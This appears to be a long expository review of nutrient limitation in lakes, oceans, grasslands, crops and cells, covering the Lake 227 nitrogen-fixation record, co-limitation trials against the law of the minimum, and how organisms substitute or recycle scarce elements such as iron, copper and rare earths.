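Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria appeared within weeks of the first cut. The nitrogen dose that ended in 1990 was 2.2 grams per square metre a year. Fixation later replaced about half of it in most years and nearly all of it in 2004 and 2005. The mass of algae varied widely from year to year, but its average did not differ significantly between the three periods.

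Chlorophyll fell when nitrogen became scarce, because nitrogen-starved algae contain less of the pigment for their mass. Anyone judging the lake by chlorophyll alone would have concluded that it had fewer algae.

Higgins, Paterson and colleagues (2018), in *Biological Nitrogen Fixation Prevents the Response of a Eutrophic Lake*, extended the record to 2013. They found that fixation doubled after 1990, and that in 2011 it supplied 72 to 86% of the new nitrogen entering the surface water between May and October. The lake still held about 20 times as much algae as four unfertilized lakes nearby.

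The fixers did fail once, in 1996. The team had added pike, which by then had eaten all the minnows. *Daphnia*, small crustaceans that the minnows had kept rare, multiplied and grazed the algae heavily. Fixation dropped to zero that year, and the mass of algae fell to its lowest level in the record. The following year the *Daphnia* declined and the fixers returned. As in the iron experiments, heavy grazing can prevent a bloom even when there are enough nutrients.

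### Limits today and limits over decades

Lake 227 had received no nitrogen fertilizer for 22 years, yet a midsummer visitor would probably blame nitrogen for its bloom. In his 2012 review, Schindler imagines scientists running standard bottle tests there, finding extreme nitrogen limitation and recommending cuts in nitrogen pollution. The test results would be right, because adding nitrogen would speed up growth that week. But the recommended cuts could not shrink the bloom, because there would be no nitrogen pollution to remove.

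Ecologists distinguish the proximate limiting nutrient, which limits growth now, from the ultimate limiting nutrient, which limits it over the long run. Tyrrell applied the distinction to the ocean in 1999. As Andersen, Taylor and colleagues (2025) summarize the argument in *Nitrogen fixation may not alleviate stoichiometric imbalances that limit primary production*, nitrogen controls growth in the sea over hours to years. Where nitrogen is scarce relative to phosphorus, nitrogen-fixing organisms have an advantage and add more usable nitrogen, so its total amount follows the supply of phosphorus over centuries to millennia.

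This is compatible with the law of the minimum, but describing an input as "limiting" is incomplete without specifying a period of time. It also leaves the length of that period open. A lake manager can concentrate on phosphorus if fixation corrects a shortage of nitrogen within a few years, but if it takes centuries, nitrogen is the limit for every practical purpose.

### The case for controlling nitrogen too

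Scott and McCarthy (2010), in *Nitrogen fixation may not balance the nitrogen pool in lakes*, reanalysed the Lake 227 record and reached the opposite conclusion from Schindler's team. After the nitrogen fertilizer stopped, total nitrogen, its ratio to phosphorus, and chlorophyll all fell. The mass of algae also declined from 1997 to 2005, the longest steady trend in the 37-year record. Scott and McCarthy inferred that fixation had not made up for the lost fertilizer and that managing nitrogen along with phosphorus could reduce eutrophication.

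No one disputes that nitrogen fell, which suggests that growth in the lake partly depended on nitrogen stored during earlier decades. The fall in algae is weaker evidence because it began just after the pike experiment had disrupted the food web, the yearly average for algae had ranged from 1.5 to 39 grams per cubic metre, and the longer record of Higgins and colleagues shows no lasting decline.

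Bacteria in water and mud that lack oxygen turn nitrate back into nitrogen gas, which can escape to the air. This process is called denitrification. Phosphorus has no gaseous form, so more of it stays in the lake. Paerl, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, point out that blooms encourage denitrification, because their decay uses up oxygen and feeds the bacteria. A heavily polluted lake may therefore lose nitrogen as fast as nitrogen-fixing organisms add it, and remain short of nitrogen indefinitely.

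They also compiled 20 whole-lake fertilization experiments, all in nutrient-poor northern lakes. The average response was 425% when researchers added both nitrogen and phosphorus, 169% for nitrogen alone and 34% for phosphorus alone, but responses varied very widely. Schindler had already objected to a similar, earlier compilation because its phosphorus-only trials ended after three or four years, before nitrogen fixation could have its full effect. That objection is fair, but it assumes that longer trials would have shown this effect.

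Some troublesome species cannot fix nitrogen. *Microcystis*, which forms toxic blooms in Lake Erie, needs nitrate, ammonium or urea. *Decreased nitrogen loading controls summer cyanobacterial blooms without promoting nitrogen‐fixing taxa* (Shatwell and Köhler, 2018) reports that lower nitrogen inputs to one shallow lake reduced summer cyanobacteria. The share of fixers among the algae fell from 36% to 14%, and total fixation did not increase to make up for the lower inputs. Nitrogen that a lake does not use can also flow downstream and feed blooms in the sea, which is a reason to control it even where phosphorus limits algal growth in the lake.

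Andersen and colleagues set out to measure how long fixation takes to correct a nitrogen shortage. They installed 12 tubes, each 3 metres wide and open to the air and the mud, in shallow ponds in Mississippi. For three years they gave every tube the same dose of phosphorus but varied the nitrogen, from 2.2 to 110 atoms per atom of phosphorus. At the lowest nitrogen dose, fixation supplied between half and three-quarters of the nitrogen in the suspended matter, which is mostly algae. Yet chlorophyll in those tubes averaged only 16 to 18 micrograms per litre, not significantly more than in the unfertilized ponds. At the highest dose it averaged 39 to 71. Fixed nitrogen did not build up from one year to the next.

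The size of the phosphorus dose may explain much of the difference from Lake 227. The dose was 1.3 grams per square metre, more than twice as large as Lake 227's. Matching it would have taken about 9 grams of nitrogen a year, but the highest fixation rate in 37 years at Lake 227 was 2.1 grams. Fixation has a maximum rate, and a very large phosphorus supply can require more nitrogen than fixation can provide. Lake 227 is also deeper, and had received added nitrogen for 21 years before its phosphorus-only period. The Mississippi result therefore applies best to shallow, heavily polluted lakes, and three years is too short to show what happens over several decades.

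### Lakes that recovered

The most relevant evidence for a regulator comes from lakes where cities and farms reduced their phosphorus. In the 1960s Seattle diverted its sewage from Lake Washington into Puget Sound. This removed nitrogen as well as phosphorus, but the blooms shrank in proportion to phosphorus while nitrate accumulated. If nitrogen had been limiting, the algae would have used the nitrate. Lake Constance, on the borders of Germany, Switzerland and Austria, came under strict phosphorus controls in the early 1980s. By 2007 its phosphorus was almost back to the natural level, and chlorophyll had fallen with it. Schindler's 2012 review lists about twenty such recoveries.

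Blooms often do not respond at first to a reduction in phosphorus. The 2016 review by Schindler and colleagues describes eight lakes in Europe and the United States where algae declined only after total phosphorus fell below a threshold, usually around 50 micrograms per litre. The law of the minimum predicts this, because above the threshold something else, often light, limits the algae.

Paerl and colleagues reply that measures aimed at one nutrient usually reduce both, so it is hard to credit the recoveries to phosphorus control alone. They add that some improvements did not last, as in Lake Erie. Schindler and colleagues blame that decline on farm phosphorus, which the original controls did not cover. The recoveries show that cutting phosphorus far enough can be sufficient, but not that cutting nitrogen as well would have been useless, since this has been tested separately in few lakes.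 Schindler also cites an estimate that controlling both nutrients in the Baltic Sea would cost 3.1 billion euros, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone.

### Phosphorus stored in the mud

Recovery can take decades because a lake keeps much of its phosphorus. Dead algae carry it to the bottom, where some of it binds to ferric iron. When decay uses up the oxygen, bacteria convert the iron to the more soluble ferrous form, and the phosphate returns to the water with it. The phosphate feeds another bloom, whose decay uses up more oxygen. Sulfide also binds iron, which leaves less of it to bind phosphate again.

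In shallow, iron-poor lakes that the wind stirs repeatedly, mud can supply 90% of the phosphorus that enters the water in summer. Full recovery may then lag behind cuts in phosphorus inputs by 10 to 40 years. Lake 304 recovered without this delay, perhaps because its mud had only two years of extra phosphorus to release. Lake 227's mud also released little in the early years, even after months without oxygen.

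Bacteria in the mud use nitrate in place of oxygen, which delays the release of phosphate, so cutting nitrate can sometimes increase the phosphorus supply. Managers can also treat the mud directly. At Gross-Glienicke, a German lake, they added iron and pumped oxygen into the deep water. Total phosphorus fell from 500 to between 30 and 40 micrograms per litre, and average chlorophyll from 49 to 6.5.

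Old phosphorus may also have contributed to a recent setback in United States lakes. The share with low chlorophyll fell from 46% in 2012 to 31% in 2022, although nutrient inputs from outside changed little. In *Preferential nitrogen retention characterizes current eutrophication in United States lakes*, Zhou, Peñuelas and colleagues (2026) followed 121 lakes through three national surveys and modelled how much nitrogen and phosphorus the lakes stored and released. They estimate that in 2017, 76% of the lakes were removing more phosphorus from the water than they returned to it, but by 2022 only 43% were. Over the decade, most lakes also went from retaining phosphorus more strongly than nitrogen to retaining nitrogen more strongly.

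Zhou and colleagues see this as a challenge to controlling phosphorus alone. Mud releasing phosphorus from earlier pollution could also explain it, and the remedy might then be to treat the mud. Three surveys and a set of modelled flows are not enough to decide between these explanations.

### What nitrogen from the air costs

The cyanobacteria of Lake 227 had access to far more nitrogen gas than they could ever use, but converting one molecule of it into two of ammonium takes 16 molecules of ATP, the compound that cells use to carry energy. Oxygen destroys the enzyme that carries out this conversion, so many species build oxygen-free cells for it. These cells take up 10 to 15% of the cyanobacteria's volume and contribute no photosynthesis. The enzyme also needs iron and usually molybdenum, a metal that most algae need only in traces. A cyanobacterium that fixes nitrogen therefore needs more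 light and more of certain metals than an organism living on nitrate, and it generally uses nitrate instead where nitrate is plentiful.

Organisms cannot make up a shortage of phosphorus in this way, because the air holds no comparable reserve of it. In general, an input with a vast reserve stops being the long-run limit once a replicator has the equipment to tap it, provided that the replicator can get the extra energy and other elements the equipment requires. Until the replicator has built enough of that equipment, the input can still limit how fast it grows.

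## When growth responds to more than one nutrient

If the law of the minimum is strictly true, at most one nutrient should raise growth when added alone. Ecologists have tested this prediction in hundreds of fertilization trials, and in some of them each nutrient raised growth on its own. Agricultural economists have also tested it on crops, with mixed results.

### Four treatments and five outcomes

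The standard trial has four treatments: no fertilizer (the control), nitrogen, phosphorus, and both together. The table shows five possible results, using invented yields with the control set at 100. The names follow *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities* (Harpole, Ngai and colleagues, 2011), which counts simultaneous and independent limitation, but not serial limitation, as true co-limitation.

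| Type of limitation | Control | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Both | Possible under the minimum formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single (nitrogen) | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| Serial (nitrogen, then phosphorus) | 100 | 150 | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | Yes, if supplies match needs exactly |
| Independent co-limitation, additive | 100 | 130 | 120 | 150 | No |
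| Independent co-limitation, synergistic | 100 | 130 | 120 | 200 | No |

The first three rows follow from the minimum formula if fertilizing with a nutrient doubles its supply. In the serial case, the soil starts with enough nitrogen for a yield of 100 and enough phosphorus for 150. Adding nitrogen raises the yield to 150, where phosphorus becomes limiting, and adding both nutrients raises it to 200.

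Synergy means that the two nutrients together add more than the sum of their separate gains. This is consistent with the law, although it is often taken as evidence against it. In the serial case, for example, the separate gains are 50 and 0, and the joint gain is 100. The formula does rule out a gain from each nutrient when it is added alone.

### Surveys of lakes, seas and land

Elser, Bracken and colleagues (2007), in *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers*, compiled 653 experiments in fresh water, 243 in the sea and 173 on land. In all three settings, adding both nitrogen and phosphorus raised growth more than adding either alone. Added alone, the two nutrients had about equal effects in fresh water and on land, while nitrogen had the larger effect in the sea. The freshwater result seems to conflict with the evidence that phosphorus controls algae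 in lakes, but experiments on open-water algae lasted only about seven days on average, too short for nitrogen fixation to make up a nitrogen shortage as it did in Lake 227.

Averages can also mislead. If half the lakes in a survey lack only nitrogen and the other half lack only phosphorus, the average lake will appear to respond to both. Harpole and colleagues avoided this problem by individually classifying 641 trials that included all four treatments. They counted a response only if growth was at least 38.5% above the control, the threshold that best matched conventional significance tests.

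| Result | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 114 | 18% |
| Independent co-limitation | 65 | 10% |
| Serial limitation | 141 | 22% |
| Single limitation | 95 | 15% |
| Some negative response | 95 | 15% |
| No response | 131 | 20% |

Harpole and colleagues add the first two rows together and reject the law for at least one trial in four. This overstates the case, because the threshold can make serial limitation look simultaneous. If a lake has enough nitrogen for a yield of 100 and enough phosphorus for 130, adding nitrogen alone raises growth by 30%, which is too little to count as a response. Only the 65 trials with independent co-limitation clearly contradict the law. That number is uncertain, since a lower threshold would add many more such trials, some of them because of chance variation.

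The negative responses do not fit the formula either, because it predicts that surplus nutrients are harmless. In 59 trials, adding one nutrient alone reduced growth, but adding both reversed the loss. Fertilizer can reduce growth by unbalancing a plant's internal chemistry, acidifying the soil or attracting more grazers.

### Grasslands and forests under one protocol

Surveys combine trials with different doses and methods, but the Nutrient Network, a group of ecologists, runs the same experiment at many grasslands. In *Grassland productivity is limited by multiple nutrients* (2015), Fay, Prober and colleagues report results from 42 sites on five continents. They fertilized plots 5 metres square with nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium in all eight combinations, and harvested samples for three to five years. Nitrogen alone raised growth by 18%, phosphorus alone by 9%, and the two together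 by 40%. Nutrients limited growth at 31 sites, and at 29 of these at least one pair of nutrients was co-limiting.

In the first year the potassium treatment also contained nine other elements, including iron, zinc and molybdenum. The treatment had no effect on average, but a shortage of something in it helped limit growth at more than half the sites. It is not possible to tell from this design whether that was potassium or one of the trace elements.

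*Interactions among nutrients govern the global grassland biomass–precipitation relationship* (Fay, Gherardi and colleagues, 2025) extended the trial to 71 grasslands and up to 14 years. The average gains were similar: 43% for both nutrients together, 23% for nitrogen and 6% for phosphorus. Nitrogen and phosphorus were synergistically co-limiting at 15 sites and additively co-limiting at 21. Another 16 sites responded to only one of the two, and 15 to neither. The 21 additive sites are the strongest evidence against the strict law, since serial limitation could explain the synergistic ones.

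The wetter grasslands grew more, and the increase in growth with rainfall was 19% steeper with one added nutrient, 33% with two and 51% with three. The team did not water any plots, and the sites differed in many ways besides rainfall, but the pattern suggests that water and nutrients limit growth together.

Forests take longer to respond. Blumenthal, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Nitrogen and phosphorus co‐limitation of tree growth in northern hardwood forests*, measured trees in 13 New Hampshire stands. In the first four years, the ten older stands responded mainly to phosphorus and the three youngest mainly to nitrogen. Over eight years, both nutrients raised growth, and their effects were additive. A forest that seems limited by one nutrient early in a trial may therefore be limited by two.

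Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Nitrogen and Phosphorus Limitation Does Not Amplify Potassium‐Induced Increase*, found no greater benefit from potassium in land plants when nitrogen and phosphorus were plentiful. Potassium should have helped more under those conditions if it limited plants only after the other two nutrients.

### The ocean

*Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) compiled 159 assessments of which nutrients limit phytoplankton growth, mostly from experiments on bottled seawater. Nitrogen was the first limiting nutrient in 39% and iron in 32%. In another 9%, phytoplankton grew only when researchers added both nutrients. These cases lay mainly between the nitrogen-poor subtropical waters and the iron-poor regions where deep water rises. Growth responded to more than one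 nutrient in 43% of the experiments, including cases of serial limitation, where adding a second nutrient increases growth further once the first has been supplied.

Chlorophyll increased faster when researchers added more nutrients. Its average growth rate was 0.03 per day with none, 0.20 with one, 0.42 with two and 0.73 with three, which is fast enough to double chlorophyll in just under a day. The number of nutrients explained only about a fifth of the variation, and part of the trend arose because researchers more often added several nutrients in warm water, where algae grow faster. The same pattern could also occur if only one nutrient limited growth at a time, with another becoming limiting once the first was supplied.

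Some of the later limits are trace metals. In parts of the Southern Ocean, manganese limits growth along with iron, and in the southeast Atlantic, cobalt can limit growth after researchers add nitrogen and iron. Most Southern Ocean experiments added only iron, so they could not have detected a second limit.

The minimum formula nevertheless did well at identifying the scarcest nutrient. Browning and Moore compared the nutrients in each water sample with the average needs of plankton, much as in the Drake Passage example. The nutrient they predicted was the limiting one in 74% of cases and one of two co-limiting nutrients in another 16%. In most of the remaining cases no added nutrient was limiting, and they named the wrong nutrient only once.

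### Sharp limits and smooth curves in crops

Farm experiments test a further part of the law, the straight rise in yield followed by a flat plateau. The German agronomist Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich proposed a curve instead:

yield = A(1 − e^(−cx))

Here A is the maximum yield, x is the supply of a nutrient and c sets how quickly the yield approaches the maximum. Each equal dose closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If the first dose brings a crop to 50% of its maximum, the second brings it to 75% and the third to 87.5%.

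The curve is consistent with the claim that one input limits growth at a time, unless a model multiplies the curves for two nutrients, as the Mitscherlich-Baule model does, instead of taking the lower one.

*A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response* (Grimm, Paris and Williams, 1987) compared the straight-line minimum formula with the smooth polynomial curves that earlier researchers had chosen for five irrigated crops. The table gives the share of the variation in yield that each model explained.

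| Crop | Minimum formula | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| Cotton | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Wheat | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Sugar beets | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| Corn silage | 71.3% | 75.8% |

Formal tests favoured the minimum formula for corn, cotton and wheat, and were inconclusive for the other two. The differences in fit are small, though, so a good fit to one model is only weak evidence for it.

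Paris (1992), in *The von Liebig Hypothesis*, tested five models on a well-known set of corn yields with varying nitrogen and phosphorus. The best was a hybrid in which yield follows a Mitscherlich curve for whichever nutrient is limiting. This supports the law's claim that one input limits yield at a time, but not its claim that yield rises in a straight line with that input. *The Return of von Liebig's "Law of the Minimum"* also favored the minimum formula over the Mitscherlich-Baule model.

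Later work was less favourable. *A strong test of the von Liebig hypothesis* (Berck, Geoghegan and Stohs, 1998) tested the law without assuming a particular curve relating yield to inputs. It used 12 corn and wheat experiments from the same series as Grimm and colleagues, each with 13 combinations of water and nitrogen. Under the law, some combinations must give equal yields because they differ only in an input that is not limiting. The law allows 82 patterns of equal and unequal yields. In eight experiments, none of these patterns fitted the data within experimental error, and in the other four at least one did. A weaker test, which checked whether the supposedly non-limiting input raised yields on average, did not reject the law in any of the 12 experiments.

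### How an uneven field hides a sharp limit

A smooth curve for a whole field does not prove that each plant responds smoothly. Suppose a field has ten plots, whose water supplies allow yields of 1, 2, 3, up to 10 tonnes. The farmer spreads nitrogen evenly, and each plot follows the minimum formula exactly. Enough nitrogen for 2 tonnes per plot gives an average yield of 1.9 tonnes, because only the driest plot falls short. Enough for 4, 6, 8 and 10 tonnes gives averages of 3.4, 4.5, 5.2 and 5.5. The gains shrink steadily, although no single plot has a curved response.

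The field also appears co-limited, because its dry plots respond to water and its wet plots respond to nitrogen. When each plot has enough nitrogen for 6 tonnes, the average yield is 4.5 tonnes. Adding enough nitrogen for one more tonne per plot raises the average to 4.9, adding enough water for one more tonne raises it to 5.0, and adding both raises it to 5.5.

Berck and Helfand proved this in general in *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions* (1988). If the water supply follows an exponential distribution, with many dry plots and few very wet ones, the average yield follows Mitscherlich's curve exactly. They also showed that an uneven supply lowers the total yield. In the example, sharing the water equally would raise the average from 4.5 to 5.5 tonnes. Some of the co-limitation in grassland plots and lakes may similarly come from patches with different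 shortages.

### Why organisms tend towards several limits at once

Co-limitation can also arise within a single plant. In 1985 the plant ecologists Arnold Bloom, Stuart Chapin and Harold Mooney compared plants to firms that divide a budget among inputs. A plant can grow faster by shifting resources from obtaining a plentiful nutrient to obtaining a scarce one, until neither is in surplus.

Suppose a plant has ten units of effort, meaning the energy and materials it can spend on roots and uptake. One unit obtains enough nitrogen for 1 gram of growth or enough phosphorus for 4 grams. An equal split gives enough nitrogen for 5 grams and enough phosphorus for 20, so the plant grows 5 grams. If it spends eight units on nitrogen and two on phosphorus, it gets enough of each for 8 grams, the most it can achieve. In general, with the best split,

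growth = effort/(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the growth that one unit of effort allows for each nutrient.

Suppose adding a nutrient as fertilizer doubles the return on the effort a plant spends acquiring it. If the plant keeps its eight-to-two split, adding either nutrient alone has no effect and adding both doubles growth to 16 grams, which is simultaneous co-limitation. If the plant adjusts its split, nitrogen alone raises growth to 13.3 grams, phosphorus alone to 8.9 and both to 16, which is independent co-limitation. Harpole and colleagues found independent co-limitation more often in longer trials. Plants that gradually adjust their split would produce that pattern, but changes in the mix of species could too.

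Earlier work in the New Hampshire forests gives some direct evidence of adjustment. In mature stands, nitrogen fertilizer increased fine root growth, but only where researchers had not also added phosphorus. This suggests that trees with more nitrogen put more resources into acquiring phosphorus. Blumenthal and colleagues caution that such adjustments have limits. For instance, enzymes can release phosphorus from organic matter only if the soil contains some.

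Competition can also produce co-limitation, even if every species obeys the minimum formula. Where nitrogen is scarce, species that need little of it spread, and the community keeps growing until phosphorus is scarce as well. Harpole and colleagues credit a 2008 analysis by Michael Danger's group with showing this. Nutrients can also change a community's make-up without limiting its total growth. Fay reports in *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs* that nitrogen and phosphorus co-limited growth, while potassium combined with nitrogen changed which species dominated.

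### When an essential element is missing

The allocation formula also shows which part of the law still holds. Suppose the second nutrient is a trace element, and one unit of effort obtains enough of it for 1,000 grams of growth. The plant spends only about 0.1% of its effort on that element and grows almost 10 grams. If a unit of effort obtains enough for only 0.1 grams, growth falls to 0.9 grams. If the element is absent, b is zero, and growth stops no matter how much effort or nitrogen the plant has.

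The fertilization trials don't contradict this, because they tested what happens when a nutrient is scarce, not when it is missing. It is also partly true by definition, since plant physiologists call an element essential only if a plant cannot complete its life cycle without it. Researchers still have to establish by experiment which elements are essential to a particular organism, and how little of each is enough.

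## How cells replace, save and reuse scarce elements

A cell that runs short of an essential element can build itself with less of it, reuse atoms that other organisms have released, or substitute a different element that does the same job. Saving and substitution reduce the cell's need for the element (q in the minimum formula). Reuse lets the same supply serve many generations. All three can keep cells growing when the formula, applied with fixed numbers, predicts that growth will stop, but saving slows growth and substitution often creates a need for something else.

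### Growing with less

Biologists call the amount of an element in a cell its quota, and usually measure it relative to the cell's carbon. Michael Droop, whose cultures with phosphorus and vitamin B12 favoured the minimum rule, related growth to the quota:

growth rate = M × (1 − Qmin/Q)

Here Q is the quota, Qmin is the minimum quota, at which growth stops, and M is the rate that growth would approach if the quota could rise without limit. A cell with twice the minimum quota grows at half the rate M.

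*Coupling and uncoupling of triglyceride and beta-carotene production by Dunaliella salina* gives measured values for nitrogen in a green alga that lives in very salty water. In Droop's equation, M was 1.99 per day and the minimum quota was 0.053 grams of nitrogen per gram of carbon. The alga could take up at most 0.15 grams of nitrogen per gram of carbon per day. In steady growth, uptake must equal the growth rate times the quota to keep the quota constant from one generation to the next. With this condition, Droop's equation gives a highest steady quota of 0.128 grams of nitrogen per gram of carbon and a growth rate of 1.17 per day.

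| Quota (grams of nitrogen per gram of carbon) | Growth rate per day | Doubling time | Carbon in cells per gram of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.128 (highest steady value) | 1.17 | 14 hours | 7.8 grams |
| 0.106 (twice the minimum) | 1.00 | 17 hours | 9.4 grams |
| 0.060 | 0.23 | 3 days | 16.7 grams |
| 0.053 (minimum) | 0 | no growth | 18.9 grams |

Saving therefore raises the stock limit by a factor of up to 2.4, but growth slows as the cells approach it. The same percentage cut in the quota slows growth more when the quota is already low. A 17% cut from the highest quota slows growth by 15%, while a 17% cut from a quota of 0.064 stops it.

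A cell short of phosphorus grows slowly because it needs RNA to make proteins, and RNA contains phosphorus. *Global patterns in marine organic matter stoichiometry driven by phytoplankton ecophysiology* models a cell's phosphorus as the sum of the phosphorus in its RNA, DNA, photosynthetic membranes, storage and other parts. Without storage, the total is aμ² + bμ + c, where μ is the growth rate and c is the phosphorus the cell needs even when it is not growing. The squared term arises because a faster-growing cell must make its proteins more quickly and also needs more of them.

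Droop's equation describes measurements without explaining how the cell works. *The paradoxes hidden behind the Droop model highlighted by a metabolic approach* warns against treating the quota as a store, because it includes atoms already in working molecules. The equation also fails for some species. In *Temperature and Photoperiod Interactions with Phosphorus-Limited Growth and Competition of Two Diatoms*, one of the two diatoms had a flatter growth curve than the equation allows, and temperature changed the relationship between quota and growth. A minimum quota measured in one culture may therefore be wrong for another species or at a different temperature.

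### Using the same atoms again

Plankton in iron-poor water live largely on iron that has already been in other cells. When animals eat plankton or viruses burst them, some of the iron dissolves and new cells take it up, while the rest sinks. In 2003 the FeCycle expedition marked a patch of iron-poor water southeast of New Zealand and measured these flows without adding any iron. Philip Boyd's group estimated that about 17% of the iron the plankton took up was new and the rest was recycled. The new share could have been anywhere from 6 to 51%, because the team could not measure how much iron arrived as dust. If the share was 17%, plankton used each iron atom about six times before it left the surface water.

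Suppose 1,000 plankton cells divide once a day, and animals eat 1,000 cells a day. If 90% of the iron in the eaten cells becomes available again, new supply has to replace only the other 10%, enough for 100 cells. The plankton then produce ten times as many cells as the new iron alone could support. But their number stays at 1,000, because the recycled iron only replaces iron from the eaten cells. If the new supply stopped, the population would shrink by 10% a day.

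More efficient recycling can still increase the population if new iron keeps arriving. If 95% of the iron were recycled, the same new supply would replace the iron lost from 2,000 cells a day. The population would slowly double, using new iron that would otherwise have replaced iron lost to the deep sea.

### Doing without iron in photosynthesis

Photosynthesis depends on a series of proteins that pass electrons from one to the next. One of them, ferredoxin, uses a cluster of iron and sulfur atoms to carry electrons away from photosystem I, a large light-capturing complex. According to *Divergent functions of two clades of flavodoxin in diatoms mitigate oxidative stress and iron limitation*, ferredoxin may hold as much as 30 to 40% of a phytoplankton cell's iron. Such proteins probably arose when the Earth had almost no free oxygen and dissolved iron was plentiful.

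Many algae can replace ferredoxin with flavodoxin, which carries electrons on an organic molecule instead of iron. If ferredoxin held 30 to 40% of a cell's iron and flavodoxin replaced all the ferredoxin, the same amount of iron would support 1.4 to 1.7 times as many cells. However, flavodoxin is a less efficient carrier, according to *A global ocean atlas of eukaryotic genes*.

Algae also reverse the swap when iron returns. In *Molecular and physiological acclimation to low light and iron scarcity*, iron-starved cells of the small alga *Pelagomonas calceolata* reduced the activity of their flavodoxin gene within 15 minutes of receiving iron. After three hours, the gene's activity had fallen to the level in well-supplied cells. The amount of flavodoxin protein fell more slowly, and the drop was significant during the experiment only in bright light.

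### Trading iron for copper

Another carrier in the same chain, cytochrome c6, also contains iron. Some algae instead use plastocyanin, a protein that does the same job with copper. The swap may reduce an alga's iron requirement by up to 10% in the open ocean, much less than flavodoxin can.

The diatom *Thalassiosira oceanica*, which lives in the open sea, needs more copper than its coastal relatives, and the copper protein plastocyanin accounts for the whole difference. Copper is scarce there too, but less scarce than iron relative to the diatom's needs, so using copper in place of iron makes sense. When copper runs short, however, electrons move more slowly through the photosynthetic chain even if the cell has enough iron. *Contrasting effects of copper limitation on the photosynthetic apparatus* (Hippmann, Schuback and colleagues, 2017) reports that low copper cut plastocyanin in one strain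 to a quarter of its usual level and reduced the amount of carbon the strain fixed.

Other algae can make either plastocyanin or the iron protein cytochrome c6. *Iron metabolism strategies in diatoms* lists 23 diatom species with signs of a plastocyanin gene, which they probably acquired from other organisms. At least two of these make plastocyanin when iron is scarce and rely on cytochrome c6 when it is plentiful. Many green algae replace plastocyanin with cytochrome c6 when copper is scarce, according to *Ion and metabolite transport in the chloroplast of algae*.

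Replacing iron with copper may help explain why some plankton respond to both metals. *Iron–Nutrient Interactions within Phytoplankton* describes experiments in the Bering Sea in which iron raised growth most, copper alone raised it somewhat, and the two together had a synergistic effect. Copper could have reduced the cells' need for iron by allowing them to make plastocyanin, but it also helps some algae take up iron, so the experiments don't show which process was responsible.

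### Substitutes for zinc and phosphorus

Many algae can use either zinc or cobalt in carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that converts bicarbonate into carbon dioxide that the cell can fix. Bicarbonate is the main form of dissolved carbon in seawater. Some diatoms can also use cadmium, which is poisonous to most organisms. Algae that switch to cobalt may run short of that instead. Saito and colleagues calculated that the ocean's freely available cobalt could support even less plankton than its iron.

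Cell membranes consist largely of lipids, many of which contain phosphate. Van Mooy and colleagues reported in 2009 that phytoplankton in phosphorus-poor water save phosphorus by making membrane lipids that contain sulfur or nitrogen instead. In the Sargasso Sea, where phosphate was below 10 nanomoles per litre, only 1.3% of the phosphate that plankton took up went into phospholipids. In a part of the South Pacific with more than ten times as much phosphate, 17% did.

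Seawater contains about 28 millimoles of sulfate per litre, nearly three million times the phosphate concentration in the Sargasso Sea, so replacing phospholipids with sulfur-containing lipids does not create a new shortage. The cell does need the enzymes to make these lipids. The marine bacteria that Van Mooy's group grew, which feed on organic matter, made only phospholipids. The substitution saves a limited amount of phosphorus, because the cell still needs it for RNA and DNA.

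### Microbes that need rare earths

The rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals, including lanthanum, cerium and the other lanthanides. Biologists long assumed that living things did not use them, partly because they barely dissolve in water. *Methylacidiphilum fumariolicum*, a bacterium from a volcanic mudpot near Naples, changed this view. It lives on methane in hot, strongly acidic mud, and at first it grew in the laboratory only when researchers added water from the mudpot.

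Chemistry World's *Bacterium found in volcanic mudpots shown to need rare earth metals to survive* reports that researchers took six years to find the missing ingredient. They first ruled out vitamins and other organic substances. Chemical analysis then showed that the mudpot water contained 100 to 1,000 times the normal concentration of rare earths, according to the Max Planck Society's *Rare earths in bacteria* (2013). Meanwhile, the biochemist Thomas Barends was studying the structure of methanol dehydrogenase, which these bacteria use to process the methanol they make from methane. Related bacteria were known to have calcium in this enzyme, but here it contained a metal that Barends couldn't identify until he tried cerium in a computer model.

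*Rare earth metals are essential for methanotrophic life in volcanic mudpots* (Pol, Barends and colleagues, 2014) showed that the bacterium cannot grow without lanthanides. It grew equally well on lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium or neodymium, according to Science News' *Surprising metals found in microbes*. The limiting input was therefore the combined supply of these metals, and counting any one metal alone would have underestimated it.

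Most methane-eating bacteria have genes for both a lanthanide enzyme and a calcium enzyme. In *MxaY regulates the lanthanide-mediated methanol dehydrogenase switch in Methylomicrobium buryatense*, Chu, Beck and Lidstrom (2016) grew one such species with and without lanthanum. It doubled every 2.32 hours with lanthanum and every 2.75 hours without it. In a second set of cultures, the doubling times were 2.44 and 2.66 hours, with overlapping margins of error. This species can therefore grow almost as fast using calcium instead of lanthanides.

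A replicator with two ways to do a job also needs a reliable way to choose between them, and the switch between these enzymes can fail. Chu and colleagues tested a strain that lacked the gene for the lanthanide enzyme. The strain grew normally without lanthanum but not at all with it, because lanthanum turned off the genes for the calcium enzyme and the cells had no substitute. One mutation in the protein that controls the switch kept the calcium enzyme active and restored normal growth.

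A bacterium that loses one of its two enzymes comes to depend on the metal the other one uses. In *Isolation and Genomic Characterization of a Proteobacterial Methanotroph Requiring Lanthanides*, Kato, Takashino and colleagues (2020) found a strain in a Japanese pond that could no longer make the calcium enzyme, probably because it had lost a large stretch of DNA. On methane, it grew at 0.70 to 0.74 per day with lanthanides and 0.22 per day with calcium. Its closest known relative grew slightly better with calcium than with lanthanides.

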